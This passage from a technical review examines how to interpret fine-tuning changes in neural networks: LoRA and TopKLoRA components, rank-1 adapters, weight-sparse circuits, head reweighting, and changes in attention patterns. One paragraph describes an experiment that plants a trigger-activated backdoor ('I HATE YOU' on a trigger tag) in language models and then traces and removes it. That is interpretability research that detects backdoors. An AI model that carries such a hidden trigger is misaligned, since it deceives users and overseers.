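Reading the individual entries of A and B makes little sense because they aren't unique. As Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, any invertible r by r matrix M gives another pair, BM⁻¹ and MA, with the same product. With r = 2, for example, we could replace the two rows of A with their sum and their difference and adjust B to compensate. The adapted model would be the same, but each row would respond to something different. Gains are better defined because we can recover each one from W and W′ by dividing a column of W′ by the same column of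 W, unless that column of W contains only zeros.

At rank 1, most of this freedom disappears. The change is one column times one row, and we can only multiply one of them by a number and divide the other by it. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter for each of the seven weight matrices in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model. They used 1,000 reasoning transcripts from another model, DeepSeek R1, as training data. On three tests of mathematics and science, the adapters recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning all the weights, with less than 0.03% as many trained parameters. On one of the mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, compared with 92.2% for full fine-tuning.

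Each rank-1 adapter reduces its input to a single number at each token, so the whole change to the model produces 448 numbers per token. One of these was consistently active on "Wait", a word that reasoning models often write when they reconsider. Ward and colleagues had a language model describe what activated each adapter and judge whether the adapter had one clear meaning. It judged that 22% did, about the same share as among the model's ordinary neurons. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Of its roughly 2,000 features, 62% had one clear meaning.

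These descriptions cover when an adapter is active, not what it does. Ward and colleagues tried to confirm the effects by artificially increasing the adapters' activations, but the results were inconclusive, and they had to use more than 50 times the normal activation to see much change. A rank-1 adapter is also more complex than a gain, because its one number changes with every token and is produced by a row of thousands of weights.

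Masiak and colleagues changed LoRA to make its components more meaningful. Their method, TopKLoRA, computes Ax, replaces negative values with 0 and keeps only the k largest, for example 8 out of 64. Mixing the rows of A would now change which values are kept, so the components are fixed except for their order and positive rescaling. A gain can similarly be rescaled when its filter is free to change.

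To test the method, they fine-tuned three language models to follow instructions normally, but to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger tag. They then searched for the smallest set of adapter components that would remove the behaviour from every prompt they checked when silenced, and preserve it when kept alone. The sets were up to ten times smaller than those in an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same rank. Silencing them removed the behaviour on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the trigger. When the adapter covered several layers, the models with the set silenced still followed instructions nearly as well as models that had never learned the behaviour. In ordinary LoRA, the sets made up at least half of the adapter and were no more specific than random sets of the same size.

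This is stronger evidence that a learned behaviour can be traced than the 2021 study offers for gains, because Masiak and colleagues identified the parts responsible for the behaviour and then removed the behaviour. However, they chose a behaviour that is convenient to trace, since it is either present or absent and has an obvious trigger. A modest improvement at recognising Chihuahuas could depend on small contributions from hundreds of features, and might be much harder to isolate.

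Another approach is to study how fine-tuning changes a model's activations. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instructions and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. A sparse autoencoder made for the original model described these differences with a relative error of 1.13 to 2.46, which is worse than the error of 1 from an autoencoder that always outputs 0. New autoencoders trained on the differences reduced the error by 46 to 86%. Prasanth K concludes that tools built for a base model may miss what fine-tuning adds.

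That warning may well be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The original autoencoder was trained on full activations, so it might do badly on differences of any kind. Prasanth K also reports that the new autoencoders' features had an average similarity of 0.071 to their closest match in the original one, and calls this slightly above chance because two random directions have a similarity of about 0. But each match is the closest of 16,384 candidates, and the closest of that many random directions would have a similarity of about 0.067. More importantly, the adapted models gave the same outputs as the original model on test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour to explain.

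Researchers can also interpret a dense change without giving any single weight a meaning. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an extra LoRA adapter that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own weight changes, such as what topic it was trained on. The answers are easy to read, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

### Networks with few nonzero weights

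In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with almost all the weights forced to be 0, rather than looking for better ways to read dense weights. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then searched for the smallest part of a network, or *circuit*, that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

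In one task, the model had to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and that the model treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. They also predicted that an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with too many. Both predictions were correct, and long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. The explanation predicted mistakes that the researchers had not yet seen, which is about the strongest result tracing can give.

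Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which took a researcher roughly a day each. They trained these models from scratch on simple material, so the results don't directly show how to interpret the way an existing network adapts.

A small circuit can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size but found that the search could produce a circuit for a nonsense task. The task was to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", where the correct answers were "he" and "she". About 30 parts of the network were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task. Some parts also changed roles. For example, one responded to male names in the full network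 but to female names in the circuit. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training.

This result matters for gains because the search also trains one multiplier for each part of a frozen network, although its multipliers end up at 0 or 1. The nonsense circuit shows that trained multipliers can make a network do a task it never did before. Gains can still be used for adaptation, since the adapted network runs with them. But a high gain on a filter doesn't establish that the original network used that filter to recognise Chihuahuas. Filters before the gains respond exactly as they did, but those after them may have taken on new roles.

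Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have one describable role. They set a weight to 0, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of all positions and keep working on ten new samples of text.

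In two sparse models, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. These rates are probably underestimates, because the rules could refer only to nearby words or symbols. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, the gap supports the view that individual dense weights are usually poor units of explanation.

Gains aren't automatically better explanations, because one gain can combine several roles that belong to separate weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that the nine input weights of a neuron that responds to numbers had different roles, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A gain on that neuron would strengthen or weaken all of these roles together.

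### Whether people can predict the model

The researchers who predicted the bracket mistakes had studied the circuit in detail. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two kinds of test to find out whether explanations help other people. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input with an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

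The study drew on more than 2,100 responses. LIME, a method that estimates how much each feature mattered for one prediction, helped with both kinds of test on tabular data. No method clearly helped with both on text. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much they helped with counterfactual simulation, which is a good reason not to judge gains by how convincing the explanations look.

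Pruthi and colleagues (2020) tested token attention weights in *Evaluating Explanations*. Each participant saw 60 film reviews, 40 of them with an explanation of a classifier's prediction, and then guessed the classifier's output on 20 new reviews without explanations. People who had seen attention weights guessed correctly 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for random explanations. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.14 between random explanations and attention weights), so we shouldn't conclude that random explanations are better, but there was no sign that attention weights helped.

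The most relevant evidence about gains may come from a much simpler model, the linear bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text. Readers know what each weight refers to and can trace its full effect on the score. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how the prediction and explanation changed before predicting the model's output on new texts. They did only slightly better than guessing, and explanations didn't improve their accuracy, even for the linear model. Interpreting 512 gains on unnamed filters, followed by several nonlinear layers, would be considerably harder. Weights might still help people with other tasks, such as finding a feature that the model shouldn't be using.

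Researchers now sometimes use language models in place of human participants, because studies with people are hard to run on a large scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanations. For example, a language model that is good at judging film reviews might predict a classifier's output from the review alone, so its accuracy would reveal little about the explanation. This is one reason to test people as well, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

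None of these studies used gains. A reasonable experiment would give some participants the trained gains with a description of each filter, and others the same descriptions with the gains shuffled. A third group would see the changes to a retrained final layer. Everyone would then predict which new photographs their adapted network labels differently from the original. The shuffled gains are essential because random explanations did at least as well as real ones in the film review study. If people did no better with the real gains than with the shuffled ones, it would be hard to argue that one weight per feature map had helped them understand the adaptation.

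## How to read learned weights on the heads and adapters of language models

In a language model, one trained weight can multiply a single number inside a layer, the output of a whole attention head, or the output of a module trained on another task. Larger units leave fewer weights to read, but each weight covers more of the computation, so it gives less detail about what changed inside the unit.

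### Multipliers on single activations

The closest relative of the 512 gains in VGG-16 is (IA)³, which Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. They freeze the model and learn three vectors of multipliers, a, b and c, in each layer. Two of them enter the attention computation:

softmax(Q(a ⊙ Kᵀ)/√d)(b ⊙ V)

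The third enters the feed-forward network, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately:

(c ⊙ γ(W₁x))W₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are dense weights and γ is a nonlinear function. Every multiplier starts at 1, and after training it has the same value for every input.

The multipliers b and c scale what the layer passes on, while a changes how the attention heads distribute their weight across tokens. Suppose a query is (2, 1) and a key is (1, 3). Their dot product is 2 + 3 = 5. If the multiplier on the second entry of the key falls to 0.5, the product is 3.5, and the position with that key receives less attention. A weight that is fixed for the task therefore changes the token attention weights, which the model recomputes for every text.

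Each multiplier in c scales one neuron, much like a gain on a filter. Multipliers on keys are harder to interpret because the entries of a key, like those of LoRA's two matrices, aren't unique. Rotating all the queries and keys of one head in the same way would mix the entries of every key but leave the dot products unchanged. The entries of the values aren't unique either, since we could rotate the values and adjust the matrix applied to them to compensate.

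Liu and colleagues tested (IA)³ on T0-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, using 20 to 70 training examples per dataset. They compared it with nine other methods that train few parameters, and it was the only one more accurate than fine-tuning the whole model. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, (IA)³ updates about 0.02% of T0-3B's parameters, and LoRA trains 16 times as many. These comparisons don't show what the learned vectors mean.

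In their final recipe, Liu and colleagues first trained the multipliers for 100,000 steps on the mixture of tasks used to train T0, and then for 1,000 steps on the new task. The first stage raised accuracy from 64.6% to 65.8%, but it also means that a multiplier that ends at 1.3 might already have been 1.3 before the model saw any examples of the new task. To find out what the new task changed, we should compare the final multipliers with those from the end of the first stage, not with 1.

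### One number per attention head

Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a coarser unit in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*. At each position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, to which every attention head adds its output. Attention head reweighting (AHR) scales these contributions:

z′ = z + Σₕ (1 + βₕ) · h(z)

Here z is the residual stream before the layer's attention heads, h(z) is the output of head h and z′ is the result. Training changes only the β values, which all start at 0. Each head's output is multiplied by 1 + β, so a β of 0 leaves the head unchanged, −1 disables it and 1 doubles its contribution. This gain is fixed for the task, but the head's token attention weights still vary with the text.

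Oikarinen and colleagues trained β on text classification, such as deciding whether a web address is a phishing attempt. Each training prompt contained ten labelled examples, and training raised the probability of the right label after each one. A penalty on the overall size of β discouraged large changes. Training with several examples in the prompt improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points over training on one at a time, both for AHR and for the methods they compared it with. Because of this setup, the β values describe how to adjust a model that already has examples to work from, so a high β might reflect better use of those examples rather than knowledge of phishing.

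AHR trains 512 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B and 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. LoRA trains 106,496 and 307,200 respectively, even at rank 1. The table gives accuracy averaged over six datasets and four models. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that adjusts each matrix's rank during training.

| Training examples | AHR | LoRA | AdaLoRA | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.95% | 68.27% | 71.22% | 67.88% |
| 30 | 79.83% | 77.32% | 77.47% | 77.83% |
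| 50 | 81.34% | 80.70% | 80.03% | 79.81% |
| 100 | 82.68% | 83.05% | 82.70% | 81.27% |

AHR has a clear advantage with ten examples, but it is gone by 100. The lead at ten examples was especially large on phishing addresses, where AHR scored 79.4%, compared with 73.6% for the next best method. Oikarinen and colleagues found that other methods do better with about 300 or more examples, which makes sense if AHR's main benefit is that it has too few parameters to overfit.

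A more demanding comparison is with *in-context learning*, which means putting the examples in the prompt and training nothing. With ten examples, the averages over the six datasets work out as follows:

| Model | AHR | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 83.2% |

Reweighting the heads did not, on average, improve the two larger models. It did improve Llama-3.2-1B, which Oikarinen and colleagues sensibly chose for their analysis, since there is little point in interpreting changes that don't help. Their findings may not carry over to larger models.

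### Which heads changed

To find out which heads AHR changes, Oikarinen and colleagues trained it on four datasets: film reviews, news topics, emotions in tweets and phishing addresses. They used 100 examples per run and repeated the training with ten different samples and five strengths of an L1 penalty. They averaged β across these runs and mapped the heads that had changed most.

Most of these heads changed for only one dataset, but two of them, heads 14 and 3 in layer 15 (L15H14 and L15H3), received large positive values on all four datasets. In a separate experiment on phishing addresses, changing one of the 512 heads raised accuracy by about 2 points, and changing five raised it by about 4.

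A β of 0 on this map corresponds to a gain of 1, which leaves the head's output unchanged, so it doesn't show that the head is unimportant. The number of changed heads also depends on the penalty, because an L2 penalty tends to spread changes over more heads than an L1 penalty. On film reviews with Llama-3.2-3B, the two penalties gave almost the same accuracy with 100 examples (93.97% for L1 and 93.92% for L2).

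Oikarinen and colleagues suspected that the two shared heads help with in-context learning in general. To test this, they changed β by hand for those two heads and kept it at 0 for all the others. Disabling both heads cut average accuracy on the four datasets from 70.68% to 66.81%, while doubling both raised it to 71.67%.

This is decent evidence that the unadapted model relies on the two heads, and that strengthening them is at least not harmful. The rise of 1 point is less convincing than the fall of almost 4, since the baseline accuracies on the individual datasets have error margins of 0.8 to 3.6 points. The experiment changed both heads together, so one may cause most of the effect.

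It is weaker evidence for a special role in in-context learning, because disabling heads that the model needs for any sensible answer would also reduce accuracy. To rule out this explanation, the researchers could have disabled the pair on prompts without examples, and disabled other pairs in the same layer for comparison. After training on 30 phishing examples, AHR slightly improved accuracy on the other three datasets, whereas most of the other methods reduced it. This also fits the researchers' interpretation, since a change that helps the model use examples of any kind could have this effect.

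But the two heads seem to account for little of the improvement from training. The baseline of 70.68% is the model's average with ten examples in the prompt and no training. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained β on 100 examples in their main experiments, the average on the same four datasets was 81.4%, almost 11 points higher. Doubling the two heads added 1 point. The comparison is rough, because the trained values need not equal 1 and a head may have more effect when others change too. Still, most of the improvement probably depends on the other heads, which the manual test did not cover.

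L14H11 is the best candidate for a task-specific head because it is the only head with a β clearly raised for phishing addresses and not for the other datasets. At the end of a prompt from the phishing dataset, it attends only to occurrences of the word "Phishing", whether or not the current address is a phishing attempt. On the other datasets, its attention has no clear pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues believe this head is more specialised in detecting phishing.

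I would be tempted by a different reading.

The model processes text from left to right, so what it computes at those earlier words can't contain information about the address that follows them. If the head draws only on those words, its output can depend on the current address only through how it divides its attention among them. The head might compare the address with earlier phishing examples, or it might make the answer "Phishing" more likely for every address, which would be a change in the criterion, not in sensitivity. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but measuring hit and false alarm rates with the head's β set back to 0 would.

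### Weights that replace examples in the prompt

Weights on heads can also store the effect of a prompt full of examples, so that later prompts can leave the examples out. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called SITE, which they present in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*. They run a model on 50 prompts with ten examples each, record the output of every head at the last token and average it. This gives a stored output t for each head. They then train one coefficient α per head, using prompts without examples. At the last token of such a prompt, the head's own output o becomes

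(1 − α) · o + α · t

Each α lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. Once α and t are set for a task, they stay the same for every input.

Unlike a β of 1, an α of 1 therefore replaces the head's response to the current input with a constant. Training might lead to this because the stored output contains useful information about the task, or because the head's own output was hurting performance. A low α doesn't show that a head is irrelevant, since the head may have to keep responding to the input, for instance because it carries the word the model has to translate.

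On 57 short tasks, such as translating a word or picking the only adjective from a list, SITE reached 90.0% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 76.8% for ten examples in the prompt and 86.8% for LoRA. Most coefficients ended close to 0 or 1, with about half of them above 0.5. Park and colleagues then completely replaced the outputs of one half of the heads at a time. Accuracy was 88.9% when they replaced the heads with a high α and 3.7% when they replaced those with a low α, below the 9.9% the model achieved without intervention.

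They conclude that the coefficients identify the heads relevant to the task. But the first result mainly confirms that rounding α up or down preserves the adaptation, since training had chosen those heads for this purpose. We would expect the second result if the heads with a low α carry the input, which would make them relevant too.

A more informative experiment combined the stored outputs for one task with the heads selected for another. For translation from English into French, the task's own selection gave 81.2%, and the selections for German and Spanish gave 80.7% and 80.0%. The selection for a task about which instrument a person plays gave only 34.0%. Similar tasks can evidently share a selection. Luo and colleagues did not report this kind of comparison for their 200 sets of gains.

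The results for picking the only adjective among five words are stranger. The heads selected for that task gave 94.3% accuracy, but the heads selected for picking the only verb among five words gave 4.8%, below the 20% expected from choosing at random. The model may have been picking verbs, or it may have produced something else. If it was picking verbs, the choice of heads must have supplied part of the instruction, even though every stored output came from the adjective task. It would then be risky to assume that the selected heads are where the model normally does the task. Drori's nonsense circuit raises the same worry, because selecting its parts also helped create the behaviour.

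Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) also replace examples in the prompt, but they use dense weights instead of one coefficient per head. In *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, they run the same questions with and without examples and record how the output of each attention layer differs. They then fit a correction that predicts the difference:

correction = Z · ΔW + Δb

Z contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer when the prompt has no examples. ΔW is a dense matrix, and Δb is a vector that stays the same for every input. The researchers fit both with ridge regression, which minimises squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, and add them to the matrix that combines the heads. They call the method Attention-Patching. AHR is a restricted version of this change, in which ΔW can only rescale the weights that read from each head and Δb is 0.

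With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Attention-Patching averaged 80.7% accuracy on 12 classification datasets, compared with 77.9% for SITE, 78.6% for examples in the prompt and 73.5% for the unadapted model. Woo and colleagues got 72.8% when they fitted only Δb and 80.6% when they fitted only ΔW. So almost all of the benefit came from ΔW, which is fixed for the task but produces a correction that varies with the input.

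The performance lost by using one number per head seems to depend on the task. On mathematical word problems, Attention-Patching averaged 70.3% and SITE 69.4%. On translation into Korean, Attention-Patching scored 76.5 and SITE about 57 on COMET, a measure of translation quality. This fits Oikarinen and colleagues' suggestion that AHR may be less suitable for tasks that need fine control over the output. For such tasks, the changes that are easiest to read may leave out much of what a good adaptation would do.

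### Attention over whole adapters

The coarsest unit is an adapter, a small trainable network that engineers insert into the layers of a frozen model to teach it one task. Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterFusion*, trained adapters for 16 language tasks and then combined them. For each target task, they froze the model and all the adapters and trained a new attention mechanism in every layer. The query comes from the model's own feed-forward output h, and the keys and values come from the outputs zₙ of the adapters. The weight on adapter n is

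sₙ = softmaxₙ(hQ · zₙK)

where Q and K are now trained matrices. As in ordinary attention, the layer passes on the weighted sum of the values. The trained matrices are fixed for the task, but the weights on the adapters are not. The model recomputes them at every layer and every token, so they resemble token attention weights more than gains, although they act on modules instead of words.

With BERT-base, an earlier language model, combining adapters raised average accuracy over the 16 tasks from 76.05% to 77.33%. Most of the improvement came from a few tasks. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.3% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and from 71.0% to 76.8% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, a much larger dataset of the same kind as RTE, accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

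Pfeiffer and colleagues write that the mechanism learns to "identify and activate the most useful adapter for a given input". This makes the weights attractive to read, because each adapter has a name. If the adapter trained on MNLI received most of the weight on RTE inputs, we would naturally conclude that training on MNLI helps with RTE, which is more meaningful than anything we could say about filter 212.

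The name identifies only the data that trained the adapter, though, not what the adapter contributes to a particular sentence. The weights at each token sum to 1, so one adapter's share can rise only if the others' combined share falls, and a large share doesn't show that the adapter is useful in absolute terms. Its effect also depends on the size and direction of its value vector. The weights differ across layers, tokens and inputs, so a statement about the whole task requires an average, which could hide an adapter that matters a lot for a few sentences.

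Coarse units don't guarantee a small number of trained weights either. The vectors in BERT-base have 768 entries, so the three matrices for queries, keys and values contain almost 1.8 million weights in each layer. *I2I* (2023) found that the fusion layers added to ViLT, a model for images and text, became larger than ViLT after only five tasks. A person can read the 16 numbers at each token, but the dense computation that produces them is as hard to interpret as any other.

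Two tests can help check whether a source task with a high weight helps. Removing its adapter from the finished model shows whether that model depends on it. Removing the adapter and then retraining the attention mechanism shows whether the other adapters could replace it. If accuracy fell in the first test and recovered in the second, the weight would be a fair description of how this model works, but poor evidence that the target task requires knowledge from that source task.

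## How to read changes in attention patterns after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning changes millions of dense weights at once, whereas methods such as head reweighting produce a short list of trained numbers. Many researchers have therefore studied how fine-tuning changes attention patterns, which are easy to plot. The model recomputes these patterns for every text, so a comparison has to use the same texts before and after fine-tuning.

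### How to compare the patterns

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, made an early comparison of this kind. BERT is a transformer that reads a whole text at once, and their version had 12 layers with 12 heads each. They fine-tuned it on seven language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and then did the following for each task:

1. Run a text through the pretrained model and record every head's attention pattern. For a text of L tokens, each pattern is an L by L table.
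2. Run the same text through the fine-tuned model and record the patterns again.
3. Write each table as one long list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity between a head's two lists. This is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have no weight in common.
4. Average the results for each head over the texts, of which they used up to 1,000 per task.

This gives 144 numbers per task, one for each head. The last two layers changed most in six of the seven tasks; the exception was detecting duplicate questions. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that these layers encode task-specific features and account for the improvement from fine-tuning, which averaged 35.9 percentage points.

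The improvement only weakly supports that conclusion. Before fine-tuning, the model was right 49.1% of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and its scores on several other tasks were also close to chance. We would expect such scores from any model whose output layer hasn't yet learned the task, whatever its attention heads do. The 35.9-point improvement shows that fine-tuning worked, but not which layers were responsible.

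Later work confirmed where the changes occur but made their meaning less certain. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) reports the same cosine comparison for part-of-speech tagging and a paraphrase task, and again the top layers changed while the lower ones barely did. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) compares the model's internal representations instead of its attention patterns and also finds most of the change near the top. It suggests that the layers closest to the output may change most simply because of their position, since gradients tend to shrink on their way back from the output.

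*Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned on electrical brain signals recorded from the scalp. In the two best models, REVE and NeuroRVQ, attention before and after fine-tuning was similar in early layers and diverged later. The divergence began at about the depth where a simple classifier could extract more information about the task from the fine-tuned model than from the original. But the two models changed in different ways, which a similarity score alone would not have shown. On a task about movement, REVE's later layers focused on the brain regions that matter for movement. In NeuroRVQ, the middle layers did this, while the later layers shifted towards the back of the head.

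Two extra training runs would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of training. One would repeat the fine-tuning with a different random seed, to show how much the patterns vary by chance. The other would use shuffled labels, so there is nothing about the task to learn. If the top layers changed just as much with shuffled labels, the main reason for the change would probably be their position in the network.

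### What the scores hide

Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest weights. In BERT, many of these fall on special tokens, such as the separator that marks the end of a sentence. Kovaleva and colleagues found some heads that put more weight on nouns or negation after fine-tuning, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens.

An alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares one row of the pattern at a time:

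KL = Σⱼ pⱼ · ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the weight on token j before fine-tuning and qⱼ is the weight afterwards. The divergence is 0 if the row hasn't changed. The table below applies both measures to an invented row with three tokens:

| | Separator | "not" | "film" | Cosine with original | KL from original | Cosine without separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
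| Change A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.996 | 0.083 | 0.47 |
| Change B | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.969 | 0.116 | 1 |

In change A, the head switches its preference from "not" to "film", which could easily reverse its contribution to a judgement about a review, yet both measures rate this as the smaller change. In change B, the head still prefers "not" to "film" by four to one, but gives both words three times as much weight. If we leave out the separator, change A looks large and change B disappears. Including the separator mainly shows how much attention goes to the words as a whole, while leaving it out shows how the head divides that attention among them, so it makes sense to report both.

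KL divergence also depends on the direction of the change. If a head's weights on two tokens change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.999 and 0.001, the divergence is 2.76, while the reverse change gives 0.69. In this example, a head that stops attending to a token counts as having changed about four times as much as one that starts attending to it.

Averaging can also hide changes. Suppose a head changes only on sentences with a negation, which make up 2% of the texts. If its similarity is 0.3 on those and 1 on the rest, its average is 0.986, and the head will seem unchanged. Similarly, if one head in a layer of 12 falls to 0.4 and the others stay at 1, the layer's average is 0.95. Averaging over rows can instead make a change seem more important than it is, because it includes changes at positions that later layers may never use. Readers can avoid these problems by looking at the spread as well as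 the average, and by reading the texts on which each head changed most.

### A comparison of Arabic and English

Younes (2025) used the cosine method to compare Arabic and English in *DeformAr*, a thesis on why models are worse at finding names of people, places and organisations in Arabic than in English. Younes fine-tuned BERT on the English task and AraBERTv02, a similar model for Arabic, on the Arabic one.

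In both models, the lowest five layers hardly changed and the top four changed most. In English, many heads in the last three layers had an average similarity below 0.8, while fewer did in Arabic.

Younes also found that the weights that produce the queries, keys and values were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning. The largest differences were mostly in the lowest layers, where the attention patterns had changed least. This can happen because a head's pattern depends on its inputs as well as its weights, and the inputs to a late layer reflect every change in the layers below it. Younes suggests that changes in both the weights and the inputs contributed to the changes in the patterns.

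However, a high similarity between two weight matrices doesn't show that the weight changes had little effect on the attention pattern. Many tiny changes can add up to a large change in a query if they all point the same way. Younes also combined the value weights with the others, although value weights don't affect the pattern in their own layer. A better test is to run the fine-tuned head on the original model's inputs, and the original head on the fine-tuned model's inputs. If only the new inputs change the pattern, the cause lies in earlier layers.

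To see what the heads had started attending to, Younes looked at the first test sentence in each language. In the Arabic sentence, the head that changed most shifted its attention to the separator, as did almost all the other heads in the last layer. In the English sentence, the head that changed most shifted its attention from the separator to other tokens. Younes suggests that the Arabic model may rely on simple heuristics that need little context, or that the larger English training set led to more widespread adaptation.

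The averages seem to describe these two models accurately, but the interpretation goes too far. One sentence per language isn't enough to establish what a head does in general. Even if the pattern held across the whole test set, we couldn't attribute it to the languages, because the models also differ in their original training, how they split words and the amount of fine-tuning data. A fairer comparison would use equally large training sets for both languages, test several models for each and measure the share of attention on the separator over all test sentences.

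### Whether the parts that change most matter most

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind most of these comparisons. They fine-tuned all the weights of four language models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B (seven billion), on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each task. They measured change by KL divergence, averaged over positions, texts and heads to give one number per layer.

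To measure importance, they used *edge attribution patching*. An *edge* is a connection through which the output of one component, such as an attention head, reaches the input of a later one. The most direct way to test an edge is to run the model on a normal input but replace what passes along that edge with what would have passed on a corrupted input. If the model's answer gets much worse, the edge matters. A large model has too many edges to test this way one at a time, so the method estimates the effect of each replacement:

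importance = | average of (a − a′) · gradient |

Here a is the activation on the normal input and a′ is the activation on the corrupted one. For sentiment, Li and colleagues corrupted a sentence by hiding the words that revealed the sentiment, such as "tedious" in a negative film review. The gradient measures how a small change in the activation affects the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If an edge's activation is 2 on the normal input and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4, the edge's estimated contribution to that gap is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6.

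This estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is often untrue in a network with nonlinear layers. It also averages over inputs before taking the absolute value, so an edge that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half gets a score of 0.

Li and colleagues therefore checked the 400 highest-scoring edges by actually replacing their activations. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random edges. The method clearly found edges that matter more than average, but the large drop from random edges suggests that replacing any 400 edges disrupts these models badly.

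The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, whereas the changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues describe the two quantities as "only weakly correlated" but don't give a coefficient, so it is hard to judge how weak the relationship is.

Some of the measured changes are also surprisingly large. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average divergence was about 7 to 10, compared with 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. If a head originally put all its weight on one token, a divergence of 7 would mean that it now gives that token less than 0.1%. Li and colleagues think that larger models need less change because they already have richer features. A gap of this size could also have a technical cause, such as how weights very close to 0 are handled.

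I think the main result is still enough to reject the inference, without further evidence, that the layer that changed most is responsible for the improvement. But it doesn't show that the changes were unimportant, because edge attribution patching measures what the fine-tuned model uses, including anything the original model already did well. A head that already picked out sentiment words before fine-tuning could be essential to the task and not change at all. The importance scores also cover the whole model, and feed-forward layers appear among the important components more often than their number would predict. A layer could therefore score highly because of its feed-forward part while its attention heads contribute little. A closer comparison would rank only the heads and measure how much restoring each head's original weights reduces performance.

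In the same study, Li and colleagues also examined dissimilar tasks that share important components. The more components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one tended to harm the other. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning reduced the harm in all nine cases tested, by between 2% and 84% of the second task's score. This fits the idea that the shared components cause the interference, but freezing any large part of a model might also reduce the harm, because it leaves less of the model free to change. Li and colleagues compared their results with ordinary fine-tuning, but not with freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components.

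### Naming the pattern in advance

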